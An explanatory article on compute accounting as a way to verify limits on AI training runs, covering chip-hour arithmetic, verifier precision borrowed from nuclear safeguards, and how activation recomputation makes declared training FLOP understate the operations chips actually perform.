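# Compute accounting for AI training limits, and the gap that recomputation opens between declared and actual FLOP

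## What is compute accounting, and what is it meant to prove?

Compute accounting is a proposed method for showing that the owner of a known stock of AI chips has not used them to train a prohibited model. The owner declares what the chips did. An inspector checks the declarations, adds up the work they explain, and compares the total with all the work the chips could have done in the same period. If too little is left over for a prohibited training run, and the checks were sound, no such run took place on those chips. Researchers have developed the idea mainly for international agreements, where rival states would want evidence of each other's restraint, but a national regulator could also apply it to companies.

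### Chips, operations and training runs

In AI, "compute" means both the hardware that AI runs on and the amount of work that hardware does. The unit of work is the operation, a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. AI developers mostly use floating-point numbers, a format that stores a number's digits separately from its scale, so the usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures how fast the hardware does this work.

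An AI chip is a processor built to do very many of these simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known kinds. Each design has a theoretical peak speed, which it would reach if all its arithmetic circuits were always busy. In practice, the circuits often wait for data from memory or from other chips. Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that a chip reaches. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, puts utilisation at around 50 percent for much AI training.

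A chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly that of Nvidia's H100 in a 16-bit number format, performs 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP in one hour at 40 percent utilisation. Ten thousand such chips perform about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at that utilisation, and would perform about 7.8 × 10^25 at their theoretical peak. An inspector who knows only the number of chips, their peak speed and the hours they ran can calculate the theoretical total but not the actual one.

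Training is the process in which chips adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps so that the model learns from data. A training run is one complete training process, and for the largest models it occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference is the use of a finished model, for instance to answer a question. Both use the same basic arithmetic, so a chip doing one looks much like a chip doing the other.

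Proposed limits on training are usually set in FLOP, because total training compute has been a fair indicator of what a model can do. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early design for monitoring AI chips, lists total training compute first among the properties of a training run on which a government could base rules. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would prefer a rule against dangerous AI development itself, but they think the dangers are too poorly understood to write one, so they use the size of the training run as a stand-in. They expect it to become a worse stand-in as better algorithms get more capability from less compute and as more of the danger comes from what developers do with a model after its main training.

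A FLOP limit at least gives the inspector something to measure. The best-known example is a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, that required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. At 40 percent utilisation, a run of that size would occupy about 32,000 of the chips described above for 90 days. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses the order as its case study.

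### The prover and the verifier

The literature borrows two terms from computer security, calling the party that owns or runs the chips the prover and the party that checks its claims the verifier. The prover might be a company and the verifier its national regulator, or the prover a state and the verifier another state or an international body. Shavit assumes that the prover may gain from breaking the rules but will break them only if it can still appear compliant. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a set-up in which the prover controls the machines' workload, number formats, clock speeds and idle periods, while the verifier sees a power meter and a declaration.

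*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) mentions that cloud companies may volunteer for compute accounting to show that nobody is using their chips for large unreported training runs. For states the motive is reciprocity, since a government that slows its own AI development wants to know that its rival is doing the same. Neither companies nor states will hand over their models, data or code, which are among their most valuable secrets. Proposals therefore rely on methods that let the verifier learn whether a claim is true and very little else. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* also warns that some versions of these mechanisms could give a regulator far-reaching control over AI chips.

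The prover has to show that a forbidden training run did not happen, but a run that never happened leaves no record. Shavit's answer is to prove its absence partly by proving which other runs did take place, and compute accounting takes this approach further.

### The method in outline

In the procedure described by Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the operator of a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips do, and a verifier tests the entries. The verifier reruns randomly chosen pieces of a declared workload to see whether they give the declared results. It also uses workload classification, which means judging what kind of job a chip is doing from signs such as its power draw or network traffic. The two parties then add up the verified uses and compare them with the total potential use of the chips. The operator's case is that the unexplained remainder,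 measured in operations or chip-hours (one chip in use for one hour), is too small for a violation.

Some entries can show only what a chip could not have been doing. Training a large model across thousands of chips requires them to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a small group can serve users' requests while exchanging little with the outside. If inspectors confirm that a group of, say, 128 chips has only a low-bandwidth connection to everything else, they can conclude that it did not take part in a large training run without learning what it did instead. Scher and Thiergart think this kind of evidence is promising for the near term, but they warn that advances in training across distant sites may make it ineffective.

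In accounts built from positive declarations, the declared compute can be lower than the compute used, because chips often repeat operations during training to save memory. An operator might declare a run of 10^25 FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25.

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of compute accounting as "Medium" and estimate that it would take less than a year to design and put in place. "Medium" means that it still needs some technical innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. They assume political will on the scale of the American response to the September 11 attacks, call their assumptions very optimistic, and report low confidence in most of their ratings. They estimate one to five years for partial re-execution, so the shorter estimate for compute accounting seems to cover the bookkeeping but not every check it might depend on.

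### How the term changed its meaning

The term "compute accounting" is older than the method it now describes. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) said that AI developers had no standard way to measure the compute they used, so even a developer who wanted to make a checkable claim about its usage could not make one comparable with other developers' claims. The paper recommended that one or more laboratories attempt a "comprehensive" compute accounting of a single project, including as much of the relevant usage as they could. Developers would be accounting for their own work, but the paper also hinted at the later method by suggesting that an auditor might notice that an organisation had more computing power available than it reported using on a project, and so uncover unreported activities.

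CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, used the term similarly when it called for standards modelled on financial accounting. It argued that common accounting rules let investors and lenders compare companies, and that no equivalent rules existed for compute.

Heim and colleagues would have the cloud company that rents out the chips do the counting, instead of the developer. They define compute accounting as estimating how much compute a customer has used on a given cluster (a group of linked computers that can work on one job). They describe two ways to make the estimate. The theoretical method multiplies the chips' peak speed by the rental time and an assumed utilisation, and requires little beyond the provider's billing records. The empirical method uses hardware measurements, such as how busy the chips' cores were. Either can be useful when the provider does not know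 what the customer is running, because no single job counted in the customer's total can have used more compute than that total.

Baker and colleagues then changed the term's meaning, as they note in a footnote. They use it for comparing an estimate of the sources of compute with an estimate of its uses, to make sure that the uses legitimately account for the sources. The change is like going from adding up a customer's purchases to reconciling a company's spending with its bank balance. Scher and Thiergart had already described the comparison of sources and uses in November 2024, crediting Baker's then forthcoming work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) also takes the term from Baker. The goal it describes is for a developer to show that none of its workloads contributed to a training run above some FLOP threshold, and that the workloads together add up to the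 full capacity of its data centres.

The older sense is still in use. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) covers what a developer should include in its count when a law sets a compute threshold, and the loopholes that open if the law leaves this vague. It deals with which number to report, while a verifier in Baker's sense wants to know whether the reported numbers leave anything out.

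### Where the accounts fit in a verification scheme

Accounts of this kind are only part of verifying a rule. Baker and colleagues start from the International Atomic Energy Agency's distinction between correct and complete declarations, which it uses in nuclear inspections, and arrive at four subgoals for verification.

| Subgoal | What the verifier must establish | How a dishonest prover might defeat it |
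|---|---|---|
| 1A | The declared uses of compute happened as declared | Declare a harmless workload that the chips never ran |
| 1B | The declared uses comply with the rules | Declare a forbidden workload openly and hope that the verifier misses the violation |
| 2A | Known clusters had no large undeclared uses | Run a secret job on declared chips |
| 2B | No large undeclared clusters exist | Keep chips in a hidden data centre |

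If all four claims are true, the prover cannot have broken the rules using compute on a large scale, meaning what thousands of high-end chips can do over several months. In practice the verifier will be less than certain of each claim, and a sensible cheat will target whichever is easiest to fake, so the scheme is roughly as strong as its weakest part. A prover might also combine a small secret job on known chips with a small hidden cluster, each below the threshold. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a margin for this, for instance by setting each subgoal's threshold at half the overall threshold.

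Compute accounting, in the sense of calculations that compare totals with declared work, is a method for subgoal 2A. (Baker and colleagues also use the phrase for their whole framework, since all of it depends on accounting for the use of chips.) The reliability of the result depends on how well the other subgoals are met. Suppose a prover declares a month of inference that never took place and uses the chips for something else. The totals still match the declared work, so the accounting misses the violation. Catching the false declaration is the task of 1A. Kimpson, Baker and Graham also separate these two problems. They assume that the declared work really ran, point out that a power meter cannot confirm it, and leave the confirmation to other techniques, including re-execution. The accounts also cannot cover chips that the verifier does not know about, which fall under 2B.

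### Why count compute, and when counting is unnecessary

A large AI project consumes resources besides chip time, and in principle a verifier could try to account for those instead. Baker and colleagues compare these resources by how specific they are to large-scale AI and by their physical size. A verifier who tracks a general-purpose resource has to investigate a lot of unrelated activity, and bulky resources are harder to hide.

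High-end AI chips do fairly well on both counts. Training data and algorithms take up almost no space and are easy to copy, and developers use similar datasets for smaller AI projects. Skilled researchers are more visible than a file, but they do not spend all their time on frontier AI, and other people can learn what they know. Electricity comes closest to chips, since large AI data centres draw unusually concentrated power and often have their own substations. But power has many other uses, a prover could spread its chips over many sites to make its demand less noticeable, and tracing a power station's output to every user is hard. Some data centres use a lot of water for cooling and others hardly any.

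*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, also favours controls on compute. Compute is a physical asset, so states can place verifiable controls on it more easily than on data or algorithms, and specialised chips outperform other hardware by enough that developers cannot readily do without them. Compute could still be hard to monitor. The paper deliberately assumes that developers will be able to train large models across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, in which case a verifier would have to watch small sites as well as large ones.

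Compute accounting becomes necessary when an agreement lets the parties keep large numbers of chips running and forbids only some of what the chips could do. A cap on the computing power each party may own doesn't require it, because the verifier can ask for a declaration of ownership and then look for undeclared clusters, which is subgoal 2B alone. However, such a cap counts a chip that serves a hospital the same as one that trains a prohibited model. A requirement to carry out a particular workload, such as serving customers with the model they are paying for, is also simpler to verify, because the verifier only needs to confirm that the declared work happened.

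## How can a sum rule out a prohibited training run?

A verifier who knows how many chips a prover has can work out the most chip time available in a given period. Subtracting the chip time that verified work explains gives the unaccounted compute:

unaccounted chip-hours = total chip-hours − chip-hours explained by verified work

The verifier compares this with the amount a prohibited run would need:

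chip-hours needed = training limit in FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation)

If the unaccounted chip-hours are fewer than a prohibited run would need, no such run took place on those chips in that period. The estimate of chip-hours needed must assume the best utilisation a cheat could reach, because a more efficient run needs fewer chip-hours and is easier to hide.

### An example with 20,000 chips

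Suppose an agreement prohibits training runs of 10^25 FLOP or more, and a prover owns 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s. Over 90 days, the prover has 20,000 × 90 × 24 = 43.2 million chip-hours available. At 50 percent of its peak, a chip performs 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so a run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 5.56 million chip-hours. That is 12.9 percent of the total, or about 2,570 chips used only for that run for all 90 days. To rule the run out, the prover must account for more than 87.1 percent of the chip-hours, or about 37.6 million.

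The verifier can also subtract the full time of chips that could not have taken part in the run, such as those in Scher and Thiergart's groups of 128 chips with little outside bandwidth, without checking their declared workloads. Each group removes about 276,000 chip-hours over the 90 days, whatever its chips did and however efficiently. If the prover kept 137 such groups, or 17,536 chips, the other 2,464 chips could supply only 5.3 million chip-hours, just under what the run needs.

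The share of chip-hours the prover must account for depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. At 40 percent, the prohibited run needs 6.94 million chip-hours, and accounting for 83.9 percent of the total would be enough to rule it out. Shavit makes the most cautious assumption, that a cheat uses every operation the chips can perform. The run then needs only 2.78 million chip-hours, and the prover must account for 93.6 percent.

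Peak speed also varies with the number format. Nvidia's A100, an older chip, has a published peak of 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit floating-point numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* accounts for the possibility that hidden work uses the faster format. If declared 16-bit work fills half of a chip's time, the chip could use the other half to perform as many 8-bit operations as it could perform in 16-bit format over the whole period. In the paper's experiments, programs ran only about 1.25 times as fast in the 8-bit format, and the paper considers 8-bit integers an unlikely choice for training a frontier model. Still, the 2023 US executive order counted integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a verifier of a similar rule would have to use the faster peak.

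### What the sum takes for granted

The total leaves out any chips in hidden data centres, and electricity use would not reliably expose them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that a prover could generate its own power off the grid. Exempting small sites from monitoring would leave a similar gap. Six exempt sites with 500 chips each could together perform the run in the example, if the prover could link them efficiently. Scher and Thiergart think it may be hard to exempt even sites with hundreds of chips. Halving the permitted remainder to leave room for a small hidden cluster, as Baker and colleagues suggest, would raise the share to account for from 87.1 to 93.6 percent.

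The verifier must also know how fast the chips are. The chipmaker's published figures may be false if it is colluding with the prover, a possibility Baker and colleagues raise. The verifier could compare the chips with known reference chips, or strip a chip down layer by layer and scan its circuits.

False declarations shrink the remainder. If genuine work in the example leaves 8 million chip-hours unexplained, a prover that also declares 3 million chip-hours of fictitious work appears to have only 5 million left, so it passes the check.

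Double-counting work has the same effect. If two data centres share a run and each declares the whole of it, their declarations account for twice as many chip-hours as the run used. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes that a secure processor attached to each chip issue receipts recording how much computation went into each intermediate result. Other processors could add up these receipts, but the receipts would have to show in some detail where the operations came from, or the same operations could be counted more than once. If the accounts are kept in chip-hours, the verifier can tie each declaration to particular chips and times and reject any chip-hour that appears in two declarations.

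The verifier has to add up remainders across sites and periods before comparing them with the limit. Suppose a prover has four clusters like the one in the example and accounts for 95 percent of the chip-hours at each. Each cluster has 2.16 million chip-hours left, well below the 5.56 million that a prohibited run needs, but together they have 8.64 million. A single cluster reaches the same total over four successive quarters if the prover accounts for 95 percent of its chip-hours in each. Provers can also pool their remainders. Shavit considers several companies that each lend a few chips to a shared run, perhaps because their government forces them to, and suggests that an international verifier treat all provers as one large prover.

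### How precise the accounts must be

A prohibited run needs a smaller share of the chip-hours as the total grows. Over a year, the 20,000 chips in the example provide 175.2 million chip-hours, and the run needs 3.2 percent of them. A fleet of a million such chips provides 2.16 billion chip-hours in 90 days, and the run needs about 0.26 percent of them. To rule out the run, the accounts would have to cover more than 99.7 percent of the fleet's time.

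Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem for decades. They compare the material a plant should hold, according to its records, with what they find there. The US Department of Energy's glossary entry *Material Unaccounted For* defines the difference as the opening inventory, plus additions, minus removals, minus the closing inventory. The result should be zero if the plant handles items that inspectors can count, but some difference is normal if it handles material in bulk, because the measurements are inexact.

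Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives a formula that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) once used for the smallest loss such accounts could be expected to detect:

detectable loss = 3.29 × relative measurement error × amount handled

The factor of 3.29 comes from requiring a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the alarm threshold has to be 1.645 standard deviations above zero to keep false alarms at 5 percent. A loss has to exceed that threshold by another 1.645 standard deviations for the verifier to detect it 95 percent of the time. Lyman cites a 1990 estimate by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a large Japanese plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel. With a measurement error of 1 percent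 and one inventory a year, 246 kilograms of plutonium would have to go missing before inspectors could be confident of a diversion. The IAEA's goal was to detect a loss of 8 kilograms, about 0.1 percent of what the plant would handle in a year.

The same formula gives the largest error that a verifier of chip use could tolerate, assuming an honest prover's remainder would be zero without errors. All the rows below use a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s and 50 percent utilisation.

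| Chips | Period | Prohibited run | Share of chip-hours the run needs | Share to account for | Largest tolerable error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 90 days | 10^25 FLOP | 12.9% | 87.1% | 3.9% |
| 20,000 | 1 year | 10^25 FLOP | 3.2% | 96.8% | 0.96% |
| 20,000 | 90 days | 10^24 FLOP | 1.3% | 98.7% | 0.39% |
| 1,000,000 | 90 days | 10^26 FLOP | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0.78% |
| 1,000,000 | 90 days | 10^25 FLOP | 0.26% | 99.74% | 0.08% |

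With a 1 percent error, the accounts of the million-chip fleet could reliably reveal only a loss of at least 71 million chip-hours over 90 days, enough for almost 13 runs of 10^25 FLOP. Even the 3.9 percent error in the top row is far smaller than the error *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* found for power readings alone.

### Choosing the accounting period and the limit

Checking each short accounting period separately does not rule out a prohibited run, because the prover can spread the run over many periods. In 30 days the 20,000 chips provide 14.4 million chip-hours, and a run completed in that time would need 38.6 percent of them. Spread over a year, the same run would need only about 630 chips at a time, or 3.2 percent of each month's chip-hours. To rule this out, the verifier has to add up twelve months of remainders and keep the sum below 5.56 million chip-hours.

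The errors also add up. Suppose each 90-day balance is just precise enough to detect the run, with a standard error of 1.69 million chip-hours. If the errors in different quarters are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard error for four quarters together is 3.38 million. The smallest loss the verifier could reliably detect over the year would then be 11.1 million chip-hours, twice what the run needs. If the error is the same every quarter, perhaps because the verifier misjudged the chips' speed, the errors don't cancel, and the smallest reliably detectable loss is 22.2 million.

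Shavit's own scheme largely avoids this problem. His inspectors check randomly chosen chips for traces of a prohibited run, and a slower run goes through more rounds of inspection. He calculates that spreading a run out raises a cheat's chance of escaping detection by less than 5 percent. This seems a good reason to use some physical sampling alongside the accounts.

A verifier that keeps a running total still has reason to close the accounts often, because a yearly balance might reveal a violation only months after the prover had finished training the model. Shavit suggests that a verifier who wants to catch a run before it reaches the limit should look for runs a fraction of the limit's size. In compute accounting, though, detecting smaller runs requires even more precision.

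How precise the accounts must be depends on the size of the limit relative to the fleet. At 50 percent utilisation, the 20,000 chips could not perform a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days even if they did nothing else, so the verifier would need no accounts to rule one out within that period. A limit far below what the fleet can do leaves almost no room for error in the accounts. Sampling also gets harder as the limit falls. For a stock of ten million H100s, Shavit estimates that 58 inspections a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching a run of 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP within a month of its end. By the same estimate, catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would take 2.43 million inspections a year.

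Baker and colleagues cover only large-scale activities, partly because methods based on sampling and approximation may be unable to distinguish small violations from statistical noise. A fixed limit also becomes harder to verify over time. If the prover replaced its chips with the same number of chips that were three times as fast, the prohibited run would need only a third as many chip-hours.

### Idle and switched-off chips

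Chips are sometimes idle because of faults, maintenance or a lack of work. Idle hours count towards the total, and they stay in the remainder unless the verifier can confirm that the chips did nothing. If the chips in the example were idle for 10 percent of the period and the verifier could not confirm it, the remainder would include 4.32 million idle chip-hours, which is 78 percent of the 5.56 million chip-hours that would be enough for a violation.

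Switched-off chips are easier to verify. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a verifier could confirm a shutdown by checking the data centre's power draw and knowing what backup generators it has, or possibly from thermal images. They think this is feasible in less than a year, but warn that cutting power to a whole data centre could also stop important non-AI computers.

It is harder to confirm that a chip is on but idle. In experiments from *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, an idle A100 drew between 62.9 and 96.2 watts, depending partly on whether it had just finished heavy work, so no single power reading shows that a chip is idle. The secure processors described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* could confirm idle time directly.

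Baker and colleagues would start from active chip-hours instead of all possible chip-hours. They suggest putting an electricity meter on each server's power supply and protecting the meters with cameras and tamper-evident packaging. This would exclude idle hours from the total, but the meters must register every active hour for the result to hold. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, customers would find it very difficult or impossible to alter a cloud company's billing records of chip-hours. That is reassuring when the customer is the suspect, but much less so when the prover runs the data centre and keeps the records.

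### Counting chip-hours or counting operations

The verifier can keep the accounts in chip-hours or in operations. Total chip-hours are easy to find, but it is hard to decide how many of them a declared workload explains. If the accounts are in operations, the verifier can calculate how many a declared workload requires from its model, data and code, but has no simple way to find the total the chips performed, because Baker and colleagues put the utilisation of AI chips anywhere from below 1 percent to around 90 percent.

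When accounts are kept in chip-hours, the verifier can safely credit a workload only with the chip-hours that an efficient prover would have needed. A prover that reports a longer time might have finished the work in half that time and used the other half for a prohibited run.

This can make an honest prover fail. Suppose all 20,000 chips spend the 90 days on declared work at 40 percent utilisation, performing 6.22 × 10^25 FLOP. A verifier who thinks an efficient prover could reach 50 percent will count this work as only 34.6 million chip-hours. That leaves 8.64 million chip-hours unaccounted for, more than enough for a prohibited run. The prover would pass only if its chips averaged more than 43.6 percent utilisation.

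Counting operations instead does not help if the verifier still assumes 50 percent utilisation. At that rate the chips could have performed 7.78 × 10^25 FLOP, which leaves 1.56 × 10^25 unexplained, still above the limit. The verifier would need to measure how many operations the chips actually performed, then correct for the ones they repeated.

### False alarms and missed violations

The verifier could avoid this false alarm by assuming that nobody can do better than 45 percent. The honest prover's remainder would then fall to 4.8 million chip-hours and the estimated need of a prohibited run would rise to 6.17 million, so the prover would pass. But a dishonest prover that could reach 50 percent would also pass. It could do the same declared work in 34.6 million chip-hours and have enough chip-hours left for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

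Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumed utilisation on the best level achievable in practice instead of a large overestimate. They also suggest that the verifier could give honest provers technical help to reach that level, perhaps with compensation, but acknowledge that this would amount to technology transfer, which rival states may find hard to accept.

Random errors force a similar choice. At a false alarm rate of 5 percent, 100 honest clusters that each close four balances a year would set off about 20 alarms a year. Raising the alarm threshold from 1.645 to 3 standard deviations would cut this to about one every two years. But if the accounts were only just precise enough to give a 95 percent chance of detecting the prohibited run at the lower threshold, that chance would fall to about 61 percent.

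Lyman argues that nuclear inspectors should accept more false alarms in exchange for better detection, but his own examples suggest that alarms can be costly to resolve. By 1994, a fuel plant at Tokaimura in Japan could not properly account for about 69 kilograms of plutonium. The operator had known for years that material was sticking to the equipment. It spent $100 million removing, cleaning and replacing equipment, and took more than two years after the discrepancy became public to bring the unaccounted-for amount below 10 kilograms.

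The plutonium in the equipment was still there to recover, but a past chip-hour leaves only the records made at the time, so the parties may never be able to explain a suspicious remainder. Baker and colleagues propose escalating responses to ambiguous findings, from requests for clarification and focused investigations to more intrusive checks, temporary pauses of the clusters and partial penalties.

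## Why do chips perform more operations than the declared count?

Even an honest declaration of a training run usually gives fewer operations than the chips performed. Developers normally calculate the declared figure from model size and the amount of training data, using a formula that counts each necessary operation once. During training, however, chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. This is called activation recomputation, and it can add from less than 1 percent to more than a third to the work. Padding and restarts widen the gap a little. Some other counting habits make the declared figure too high.

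### A training step and its usual operation count

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The model is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies these numbers by its weights, or parameters, and sends the results to the next layer.

A training step starts with the forward pass, in which the chips run a batch of text through all the layers to predict each next token and then measure the error. In the backward pass, they work from the last layer to the first to calculate the gradients, which are how much a small change in each weight would change the error. The chips then adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error.

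The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, called activations. Suppose a weight of 3 multiplies an input of 2 to give 6, and the error rises by 0.5 for each unit increase in this output. The gradient for the weight is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the chip needs the activation, 2, to compute it. The chip also computes the gradient for the input, 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is used in the previous layer's backward pass.

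In the forward pass, each weight costs two operations per token: one multiplication, and one addition to include the product in a running sum. The backward pass does two calculations of this kind for each weight, one for the weight's own gradient and one for the input's. Each costs about as much as the forward pass through the layer, as *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) explains in an appendix on estimating compute. The backward pass therefore costs four operations per weight and token, and the total is six:

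model FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For a model with 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3, trained on 300 billion tokens, the formula gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Updating the weights adds very little because it happens once per batch, not once per token. Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their weights for each token, so the formula should include only the weights in use.

The formula leaves out some of the work of attention, the part of a layer that relates each token to the others in the sequence. Attention multiplies activations by other activations, so counting weights misses these operations. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) uses a common formula that includes them:

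model FLOP per token = 6 × parameters + 12 × layers × width × sequence length

The width is the number of values that represent each token inside the model. For GPT-3, with 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and sequences of 2,048 tokens, the second term adds just under 3 percent. With sequences of 131,072 tokens, it would be larger than the first term.

### Why memory runs out

Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, worked out how much memory the activations need. The team, from Nvidia, considered a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, with activations in a 16-bit format. Each layer needs

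activation memory in bytes = sbh × (34 + 5as/h)

where s is the sequence length, b is the number of sequences a chip processes together, h is the width, and a is the number of attention heads. (Attention relates the tokens to each other several times in parallel, and each of these parallel calculations is a head.)

The 34 is a sum over everything in the layer whose size grows in proportion to the length of the text. Attention contributes 11, two normalisation steps contribute 4, and the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, contributes 19. The other term comes from the attention scores. Each head has a score for every pair of tokens, so its table of scores has s × s entries. For each entry, the chip needs two bytes for the score, one byte to record whether it randomly set that score to zero (a common training technique), and two bytes for the resulting score.

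For GPT-3, 5as/h is 80, so each layer needs 114 × 2,048 × 12,288 bytes, or 2.87 GB, per sequence. The 96 layers together need 275 GB. An Nvidia A100 has at most 80 GB of memory, which must also hold weights, gradients and other training data.

Developers spread large models over many chips, but each chip can still run short of memory. In a pipeline, a common arrangement, each group of chips holds a few successive layers. To keep the pipeline busy, the first group must start on several batches before the first batch returns for its backward pass, so it stores as many layers' worth of activations as the whole model has. Korthikanti and colleagues studied four models with 22 billion to one trillion parameters, and all four needed more than 80 GB per chip in the baseline set-up.

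### Full recomputation and the ratio of 4/3

In full recomputation, the chips store only the input of each layer. For GPT-3 this takes 2sbh bytes, or 50 MB, per layer, and 4.8 GB for the whole model. When the backward pass reaches a layer, the chip runs that layer forward again from its stored input, uses the recovered activations to calculate the gradients, and then discards the activations. This takes another 2.9 GB, because the chip holds only one layer's activations at a time.

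The price is a second forward pass, which costs two more operations per parameter and token:

hardware FLOP ≈ 8 × parameters × tokens

The recomputation ratio is hardware FLOP divided by model FLOP, which here is 8/6, or 4/3. The declared count therefore leaves out a quarter of the operations the chips perform. The 20,000 chips in the earlier example can perform 7.78 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 50 percent utilisation. If they spent the whole period on training with full recomputation, an honest prover would declare 5.83 × 10^25. The undeclared 1.94 × 10^25 is almost enough for two prohibited runs of 10^25 FLOP.

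Engineers express the same difference with two measures of utilisation, which Korthikanti and colleagues adapted from Google's report on its PaLM model:

MFU = model FLOP per second ÷ theoretical peak FLOP/s

HFU = hardware FLOP per second ÷ theoretical peak FLOP/s

HFU and MFU use the same time and peak speed, so HFU divided by MFU equals the recomputation ratio. A chip with an HFU of 50 percent under full recomputation has an MFU of 37.5 percent. Developers can calculate MFU from the model's design and the number of tokens processed per second, and *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that this makes it less sensitive to recomputation than measurements from the chip. Scher and Thiergart note that HFU is easier for an outside observer to measure without access to the workload, because MFU requires knowing how many tokens the chips processed.

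The gap arises mostly in training. Inference has no backward pass, so chips don't need to store or recompute activations for one. Baker and colleagues treat HFU and MFU as equal by default for inference.

Recomputation can increase a run's time by a different percentage than it increases the number of operations. In a test by Korthikanti and colleagues, both passes through one layer of the 22-billion-parameter model took 19.6 milliseconds without recomputation and 27.2 milliseconds with full recomputation, an increase of 39 percent instead of the expected 33. They had sped up the backward pass by overlapping some of its calculations with communication between chips, so it took less than twice as long as the forward pass. The additional forward pass therefore added more than a third to the original time.

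### Selective recomputation and a formula that needed correcting

The attention scores take up a lot of memory but take relatively few operations to recalculate. In GPT-3, they account for 80 of the 114 units in the memory formula, or 70 percent. Korthikanti and colleagues proposed selective recomputation, which discards and recalculates only the attention scores and stores everything else.

| What the chips store for GPT-3 | Activation memory per sequence | Recomputation ratio |
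|---|---|---|
| All activations | 275 GB | 1.00 |
| Everything except the attention scores and what follows directly from them | 82 GB | 1.01 |
| Only the input of each layer | 4.8 GB | 1.33 |

The paper gives the recomputation ratio for this method as about 1 + s/6h, but counting the multiplications gives a smaller ratio. In the forward pass, attention multiplies activations together twice, first to produce the scores and then to combine the tokens' values according to them. Each multiplication takes 2bs²h operations per layer, so the two take 4bs²h. The backward pass takes twice as many, for a total of 12bs²h per step. The layer's weights add another 72bsh², since a layer of this design has 12h² weights and each requires six operations for every one of the bs tokens.

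Selective recomputation repeats only attention's two forward multiplications, which adds 4bs²h FLOP per layer. That is an increase of s/(18h) over the 72bsh² that makes up most of the layer's work. The paper's formula for hardware FLOP instead adds 12bs²h, the FLOP for all the attention multiplications in both passes, so it overstates the extra work by a factor of three.

*Reducing Activation Recomputation* (2023), the conference version published the following year, corrects the ratio to 1 + s/18h. For the trillion-parameter model, the first version reported an MFU of 56.3 percent and an HFU of 57.0 percent. The conference version lowers the HFU to 56.5 percent in its table but not in its text. The text also still says that selective recomputation adds 2.7 percent to GPT-3's operations, although the corrected formula gives 0.9 percent. The reported HFU changed with the formula because the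 team had calculated its hardware FLOP rather than measured them.

The mistake makes little difference to these models because their sequences are short compared with their width. If the sequence length equalled the width, the old formula would put the extra work at about 14 percent and the corrected one at about 5 percent.

The trillion-parameter model also shows that the rate at which chips perform operations is a poor measure of useful work. Each training step took 94.42 seconds with full recomputation, and 71.49 seconds with selective recomputation and a better division of the work between chips. The model FLOP were the same, so the slower version's MFU works out at 42.6 percent. Multiplying by 4/3 gives an HFU of 56.8 percent, compared with 56.5 percent for the faster version, so the chips performed operations at almost the same rate in both.

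### Recomputation inside attention programs

Most training software now has some recomputation built into its attention kernels, the small programs that compute attention on the chip. *FlashAttention-2* (2023) describes the widely used FlashAttention method, which never stores the full tables of attention scores. In the backward pass, the method loads blocks of the original inputs into fast on-chip memory and recalculates the scores from them.

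*LazyFlash* (2026) explains that attention needs two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. FlashAttention performs five in the backward pass because it recomputes the scores, so it performs seven in total where the model FLOP formula counts six. A recent kernel for 4-bit numbers, described in *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026), also begins its backward pass by recomputing the scores.

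Developers would use this method even if they had plenty of memory. According to *FlashAttention-2*, it cuts attention's memory use by a factor of 10 to 20 and makes attention two to four times as fast, since moving large tables in and out of memory takes longer than recalculating them. A prover who had to avoid all recomputation would lose this speed along with the memory savings.

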